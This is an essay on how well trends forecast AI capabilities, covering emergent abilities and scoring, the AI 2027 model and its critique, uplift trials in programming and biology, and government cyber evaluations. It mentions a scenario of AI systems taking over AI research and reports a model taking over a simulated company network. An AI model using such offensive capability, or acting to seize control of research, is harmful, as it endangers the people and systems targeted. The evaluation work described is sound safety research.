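Ord concludes that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. Even so, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, and a dozen generations could take AI well past whatever level first worried legislators.

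Anthropic already bars any of its new models that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In Ord's terms, such a rule directly sets a minimum generation time, but it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

### How trend forecasts have done for other technologies

The causes don't settle how long the trend will last, so it helps to know how well extrapolation has worked for similar trends. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, 2016) tested this with historical data on the cost or performance of 53 technologies. For many past dates, it made forecasts by extending the trend in the data available at the time, then compared them with what happened.

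In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. A forecaster can go wrong because of future shocks, which accumulate, and because past shocks distorted the estimate of the steady amount. In the simplest version of the model, with m years of data, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. The table applies this formula to an AI trend with seven years of data and to a newer one with two. It gives the typical error in the logarithm as a multiple of the error in a one-year forecast from seven years of data.

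| Years ahead | Seven years of data | Two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

These errors are in the logarithm, so they are multiplicative on the original scale. If the one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the five-year forecast from seven years of data is off by a factor of about 3 and the ten-year forecast by about 6.5.

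Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution once they had allowed for each technology's volatility. This supports extrapolating trends, as long as the forecasts give wide enough ranges. However, they tested costs and performance in established industries, where there are usually decades of data and the technology doesn't help to improve itself. An AI trend could speed up or slow down for reasons that didn't apply to most of the 53 technologies they studied.

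### How forecasts of AI have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on other questions, when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. This record covers only short-term forecasts of test scores, so it provides little evidence about when AI will be able to do someone's job.

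Many well-informed people were also surprised by METR's study. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These forecasts were too low if METR's central estimate is right, though the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, matches the top of Greenblatt's.

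People who expected rapid acceleration have a more mixed record. Their best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the project graded the predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the speedup METR had found was several months ahead of the scenario.

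The model behind the scenario did less well. It estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model made each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The doubling times then add up to no more than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. In a June 2025 critique, a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the model reproduced the past badly and that its developers had given little reason to choose this curve.

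AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged a bug in the code that calculated how much AI was speeding up research, and said the bug explained most of the model's poor fit to the past. Fixing it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

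They still defended faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more weight than the original 45%. One of their reasons was that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project would need few new skills for a 2,000-year one, whereas a two-minute task may need a skill that a one-minute task doesn't. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, partly because there are many more examples of short tasks to learn from.

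The modellers also argued that even a flawed model is better than intuition alone, and that a 30% chance still justifies preparation. That is a reasonable defence of the policy advice, but in making it they concede titotal's point about the date. Fixing a coding error and making a few other corrections moved the median by more than two years, longer than many laws take to pass. On this record titotal did better than the modellers, although he was testing how they had built the model and offered no competing forecast.

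On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, the median date for the first general AI system moved further into the future during 2025. Forecasters had apparently become too optimistic about how soon AI would match people across many kinds of work, even as it was beating expectations on benchmarks. But nobody can check either date until such a system exists, so the change shows only that forecasters revised their opinion.

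## Whether steady trends produce sudden abilities

A forecast of the overall trend is not yet a forecast of any particular ability. Someone who wants rules in place before AI can break into a power grid needs to know when that ability will arrive, and many advocates add that it may arrive suddenly. "Suddenly" can mean four things:

- with model size, if small models lack the ability and somewhat larger ones have it
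- over calendar time, if the best models lack it one month and have it a few months later
- to an observer who wasn't measuring, however gradually it grew
- in its consequences, if a small improvement is the difference between nearly completing an attack and completing it.

An ability can be sudden in one of these ways and not in the others. An ability that goes from absent to present over a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 18 months to develop at the recent growth rate. But developers don't release a model of every size along the way, so if the next model uses ten times the compute, its users will see the whole change on release day.

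### Emergent abilities in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) set out the standard definition of sudden abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart of performance against training compute, scores stay near the level of random guessing until compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above that level.

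"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists dozens of examples of sudden abilities in the models of the time. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until the version with 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

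Word in Context tests whether a model understands how a word is used. GPT-3 failed it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed with a broadly similar design and more compute. The improvement came between a version with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion, which took eight to ten times as much compute to train. There was no version in between, so it is unclear whether the ability appeared abruptly or grew steadily over that range.

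The threshold also varies between models. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat guessing on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, while its Gopher, trained with similar compute, needed 280 billion. Wei and colleagues note that better data can produce an ability in smaller models, so forecasters can't treat the size at which it first appeared as fixed.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the models had improved smoothly and that researchers had scored them in ways that hid the improvement until it was nearly complete.

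Suppose a task takes t steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^t.

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 steps |
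| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 steps |

As success per step rises from 90% to 99%, a model goes from almost never finishing a 50-step task to finishing it more than half the time. Someone who records only finished tasks will see the ability appear suddenly.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so researchers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

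Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers with partial credit for those that were nearly right, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also created jumps on purpose in image models that nobody had thought had emergent abilities, for example by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

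They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They had found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual improvement. A model whose confidence in the right option rises from 10% to 30% still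 gets no point if it gives another option 35%. When they scored LaMDA by its confidence instead, its jumps on these tests disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some claimed emergent abilities came from the researchers' analysis, and that others may still be truly emergent. This conclusion is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests.

### Tasks that give no partial credit

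All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A hacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to enter a network has not entered it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that whether a jump in scores is a mirage depends on both the score's mathematical form and what it means for mastery of the task. A jump that comes entirely from all-or-nothing scoring can still reflect a sudden increase in what people can do with the model.

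If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying improvement is smooth, evaluators can still anticipate a jump in ability by measuring performance on the individual steps of a task, provided they know what those steps are.

When attackers can retry, the danger begins earlier and grows more gradually. At 90% per step, a single attempt at the 50-step task has a 0.5% chance of success, but 100 independent attempts have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may therefore benefit from a model that looks useless on a strict test. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the single-attempt figure applies.

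Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to explain why models can finish much longer tasks after seemingly small improvements. If success per step is constant and the model never corrects a mistake, the length at which its chance of finishing falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles this length. A model could therefore double its horizon by going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step, and double it again by going to 99.75%. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before, so a benchmark of short tasks would show progress slowing down while the length of the tasks the model could complete grew exponentially.

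To see how models carry out long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of common words, each paired with a number. The models had to look up one word after another and keep a running total of the numbers, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models in one experiment got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

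The researchers also measured how many numbers leading models could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the formula held exactly, Gemini's success rate per step would be 99.81% and GPT-5's would be 99.99%. Gemini would then finish a 1,000-step task only 16% of the time, while GPT-5 would finish it 90% of the time.

The formula is too simple because the success rate per step wasn't constant. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later turns. Making models larger didn't solve this, but training them to reason before answering did. Reasoning also produced a jump that forecasters extrapolating from model size would have missed. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps when it answered directly, while R1, the version that reasons first,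 completed more than 100.

These results come from an artificial task with a single correct plan. In real work, a model can often notice and fix its mistakes, which would make success fall more gradually with task length, as it does in METR's data.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some jumps remain even when models get partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the share of right answers, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. All three scores stayed flat until the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level, and then they improved.

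For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, one much better than the other, and the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score. At some sizes, whether a model acquires an ability may therefore depend partly on chance.

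Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the jumps, but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a later overview of the research, also concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

### How well researchers can predict a particular ability

If every ability could be predicted from smaller models, none would need to come as a surprise. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such prediction is possible, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance followed a simple curve as training loss fell.

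The other 61% of tasks were irregular in five ways, and sudden breakthroughs were only one of them. On other tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was too noisy to show a pattern, or had no trend. Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern could change with details of the experiment. Performance on a test of everyday knowledge rose and fell in one study but improved predictably in another, which used the same training text but a different number of answer choices.

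Developers can make much better predictions about their own models. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%. They trained a series of smaller models in the same way and had each one answer every question 100 times to detect very low success rates. They then grouped questions that improved in a similar way, extrapolated the groups that followed a clear curve, and used those to estimate the score on the full benchmark.

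This is a strong result, but it applies to whole benchmarks. Xu and colleagues had to group the questions because models improve on them at different rates and times, even within one benchmark. They left the least predictable groups out of the extrapolation, and questions that test an ability small models don't show at all would be in one of those groups. An outside regulator also wouldn't have the smaller models unless the developer shared them.

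Predictions also get less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which researchers predicted the performance of a 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute. The predictions were useful if some of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. At the recent rate, training compute grows a hundredfold in about three years. The test covered one family of models on one benchmark, so three years is a rough guide at best to how far ahead such predictions are useful.

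When developers don't publish a model's compute, forecasters can use its release date instead. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by using earlier results to predict withheld later ones. The best method predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then used that ability to predict benchmark scores. Its typical error was about eight percentage points, which matters little when judging whether AI is improving but matters more when judging whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

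Researchers may eventually be able to forecast a new ability from changes inside a model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies how small language models learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. A simpler component, which tracks the previous word or symbol, forms first. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, this component typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it. Using the rule, Howe predicted the correct window for all 10 models in one test and 9 of 10 in another.

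The warning sign could also give false alarms. It appeared in all 10 models that Howe had prevented from learning the ability when an artificial language made the simpler component useful for other reasons. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms. The models had only a few layers, and the method requires researchers to know in advance what forms before the ability does, so it probably can't be used for most of the abilities that worry legislators.

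### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark from 2026 shows how hard these questions are at the frontier. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments that people can solve but that had defeated every leading model when the benchmark came out. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026) give these scores:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | As odds |
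|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, setup with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% | 999 to 1 |

The standard scores rose from almost zero to well over half in about six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual rate for most of that time, so a reader who followed only this average would have had no hint of the change.

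The rise looks much steadier when measured by the logarithm of the odds, which increased by about 4.5 in the four months to July and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Someone who extended that trend in late July would have predicted a score of around 60% for early September, which is close to what happened. But a straight line fits any two points, so one success is weak evidence for the method. A forecaster in March had no trend to extend, only scores near zero that would have looked much the same whether the ability was six months or six years away.

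The 99.9% score comes from the same model on the same day, so it is not a further gain over time. The foundation's standard setup is the same for every developer, while the other lets a model use its developer's own tools for managing what it keeps in view. Switching setups multiplied the odds by about 600, while six months of new models had multiplied them by about 330. These multiples are rough, since a score isn't exactly a probability and small changes in a score near 100% change the odds greatly.

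Pimpale and colleagues describe a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. A new ability can therefore appear when someone finds a better way to run an existing model. A trend based on models' release dates can't predict this, and a test before release may miss it.

### How often other technologies jumped

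AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past cases in which a technology jumped ahead of its trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace describes nearly 40 trends. Ten events each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons.

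Large jumps do happen, but they are probably less common than this record makes them look. The group chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained a jump.

Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure, as it does for language models. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy released per dollar, though it had little evidence on cost. A general in 1945 would have cared more about energy per kilogram, because it allowed one aircraft to destroy a city.

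### Dates and surprises

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent only if it could not have been predicted by extrapolation, so an advocate who calls a dangerous ability emergent in this sense can't also use the trend to predict when it will arrive.

Steady trends and sudden abilities are sometimes compatible. Success on a 50-step attack may seem sudden to people who count only completed attacks, but predictable to people who measure success on each step. An advocate can then say without contradiction that the ability is on schedule and that it will surprise most people, but has to name the measure the schedule is based on.

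The best reply for cases where no such measure exists is that an average can rise smoothly even if each task in it jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and others, 2022), which says that performance is predictable in general but can "emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly" on a specific task.

Suppose AI lacks 100 abilities today, and each will arrive overnight, with the arrivals spread evenly over four years. The average across all 100 then rises by a steady 25 percentage points a year. If three are dangerous and nobody knows the order of arrival, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them arrives in the first year. If progress is twice as fast, so that 50 abilities arrive in the first year, the chance is 88%.

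In this version, the advocate no longer predicts when any particular ability will arrive and instead uses the trend to estimate how often new ones will. On this view, faster growth still makes the case for early rules more urgent, and the surprises are real. This version also supports Sarma and colleagues' recommendation for monitoring that can detect discontinuities rather than only extend trends.

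The calculation assumes that dangerous abilities are no harder for AI than the others. If all three are among the hardest 25, none will arrive until the fourth year. They could also arrive early. Developers work hard on programming because customers pay for it, and a model that is good at programming has many of the skills it needs for hacking. A critic and an advocate who agree about the trend can therefore disagree about the danger, because they expect the dangerous abilities at different points in the order.

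## Whether a higher score means a new ability in the world

Every forecast described so far predicts a score on a test. The argument for early rules also depends on AI systems showing the same ability outside the test, where instructions are vague, other people are involved and mistakes have consequences.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers. They think this score is very weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam emphasizes knowledge of the law and neglects practical skills that are much harder to test.

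### How test tasks differ from work

METR's tasks are more realistic than exam questions, but they still leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes five differences that Kwa and colleagues themselves acknowledged:

- Software scores every task, so the tasks need answers that software can recognise and seldom call for judgment about what a good result would be.
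- The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It rarely has to economise on a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- Nothing in the environment changes much unless the model changes it.

The instructions are also unusually clear. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the designers of METR's largest set of tasks wrote them to be unambiguous and to need little background. An engineer at a company usually has to work out what a colleague wants, and often needs to know why someone built the system a certain way years ago.

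Kwa and colleagues tried to measure these differences by giving each of their longer tasks a "messiness" score out of 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the messier half of the tasks, none of the models they tested in early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. However, as Second Thoughts notes, the results were fairly consistent across levels of messiness. Messiness seems to lower models' success rates without slowing their improvement, at least in the bottom half of the scale. A lot of professional work belongs in the top half, where METR had no tasks.

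### Human time as a guide to other kinds of work

The time horizon is useful for forecasting only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) checked this on a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, wrote roughly 12,000 specific examples of them, and had 41 language models attempt the examples. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

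The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and the length of the task made little difference. A task that took people ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data. Starting from a 60% chance of success, a tenfold longer task would therefore reduce it to about 53% on Mertens and colleagues' tasks and about 34% on METR's. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between human time and success in roughly half of the 22 groups of occupations.

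Time horizons are hard to interpret when success rates hardly fall as tasks get longer. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Over the same period, the length of task at which they succeeded 60% of the time doubled every 2.7 months, which works out to growth from an hour and a half to about 70 hours. Both figures describe the same improvement, because when the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, raising it a little moves the point where it crosses 60% a long way. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. By their estimate, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which is rapid progress but would alarm a legislator much less than a doubling every 2.7 months.

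Workers' estimates of how long a task takes are noisy, and noise makes a relationship look weaker than it is, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole contrast with METR. METR's use of programming tasks doesn't fully explain it either, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was also shallow, at 0.29. The researchers suspect that METR's tasks are different because most have one definite right answer.

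The study's own tasks also differ somewhat from real work. GPT-4 had selected them as tasks where a language model could save time. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Raters could accept a written plan without seeing anyone carry it out. The study is good evidence that, across the economy, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. It is weaker evidence that AI can already do 60% of these tasks on the job.

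Mertens and colleagues conclude that if AI improves across many tasks at once rather than in abrupt jumps, governments have several years to adapt to its effects on employment. This conclusion is about the average of thousands of ordinary tasks, and AI could still gain a single dangerous ability well ahead of that average.

### What happened when programmers used AI

Another test of whether an ability works in the world is *uplift*, how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Researchers have studied uplift most closely in programming, where AI is strongest.

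*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

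This may not contradict METR's time horizons. Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour. The maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. If the participants were too, a job that took them two hours would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond what the models could be expected to do.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and published the results the following February:

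| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than the table shows, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people who disliked working without AI. It calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of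 the speedup.

Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on people's impressions, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display has little value. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

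### From more code to more software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to double, within a year, the number of *pull requests* they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each one's output before and after they started using AI.

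The company reached its target in the tenth month. When developers first used AI, their output rose by only about 12%, but it kept growing with experience and had doubled after about nine months of use. The extra changes were larger than before and more often added features or fixed bugs, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Output hardly rose in the company's oldest code. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are confident that it raised output but not about the exact amount. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it let everyone use as much AI as they liked.

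During that period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about two hours to about 12. The horizon thus grew sixfold while output doubled at a company that was trying hard to use the technology. Nobody should expect the two to grow by the same factor, but someone who assumed they would might have predicted three times the practical effect.

The extra work fell on the people who check the code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The company didn't have to undo more changes than before, which suggests that quality held up in the short run. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites telemetry from 22,000 developers tracked by the software firm Faros AI, in which review times, bugs and incidents all grew several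 times faster than individual output. Faros sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about these problems.

The gains shrink further on the way to the user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted AI with a similar person a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools:

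| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded changes to the code) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared after mid-2025, but the total ratings or downloads that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

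Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to that. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a stage is

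output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and so would an unlimited amount of code. Output can rise further only if human effort increases or AI does that part as well.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. If an attack has a stage that only a skilled person can do, improving AI's performance at the other stages makes a limited difference. Once AI can do every stage, that limit disappears, possibly after a long period in which higher scores seemed to make little practical difference.

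### The biology forecast of 2023

The dates given for some of the dangers predicted from the trend have now arrived. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already supply some of the hard-to-get knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reports that he then said "a straightforward extrapolation of today's systems" to those expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would become able to "fill in all the missing pieces", which would allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that he urged the senators to pass legislation and asked for, among other things, a system for testing and auditing powerful new models.

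The forecast was for some time between July 2025 and July 2026, and the best experiment on it took place just as that period began. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals by the filters can't explain the results.

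Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Other results from the trial hint at a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. On one task, growing cells, its members succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis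 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

Participants who had AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't spot, and people who used them more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. These results fit the worry that high scores on biology benchmarks exaggerate what an untrained person can do with a model.

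Meanwhile, the companies had begun to treat the danger as possible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company had definite evidence that its model had crossed the threshold. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

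Almost three years after the testimony, the company that made the forecast thought part of it had come true. People still disagree about the rest.

The forecast was about a risk and an ability, so it could be correct even if nobody had carried out an attack. Any safeguards that companies adopted because of such warnings would also make an attack less likely, whether or not the warnings were accurate. The laboratory trial tested novices, whereas the latest of the companies' decisions was about groups with plenty of resources. Anthropic based its judgment on its own tests of its model.

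The trial was also too small to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. With 6.6% succeeding in the group without AI, that would take roughly 300 people in each group. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both were far too high, but the trial couldn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved and people have become better at using them. By October 2026, no comparable trial with that year's models had appeared. Amodei's date was probably too early for novices using mid-2025 models, but nobody has shown whether it was too early for skilled groups or for anyone using 2026 models.

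### From simulated networks to real ones

In hacking, test scores have been much closer to what happens in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the hacking tasks they can complete without help. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026 it found that the newest models were ahead of its trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

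The Institute also tests models on simulated computer networks, which are closer to real targets than isolated puzzles are. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step task that it completed in three of ten attempts. Like many tests, the simulation left out some of the difficulties of real work. It had no defenders trying to stop the model, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The Institute therefore said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

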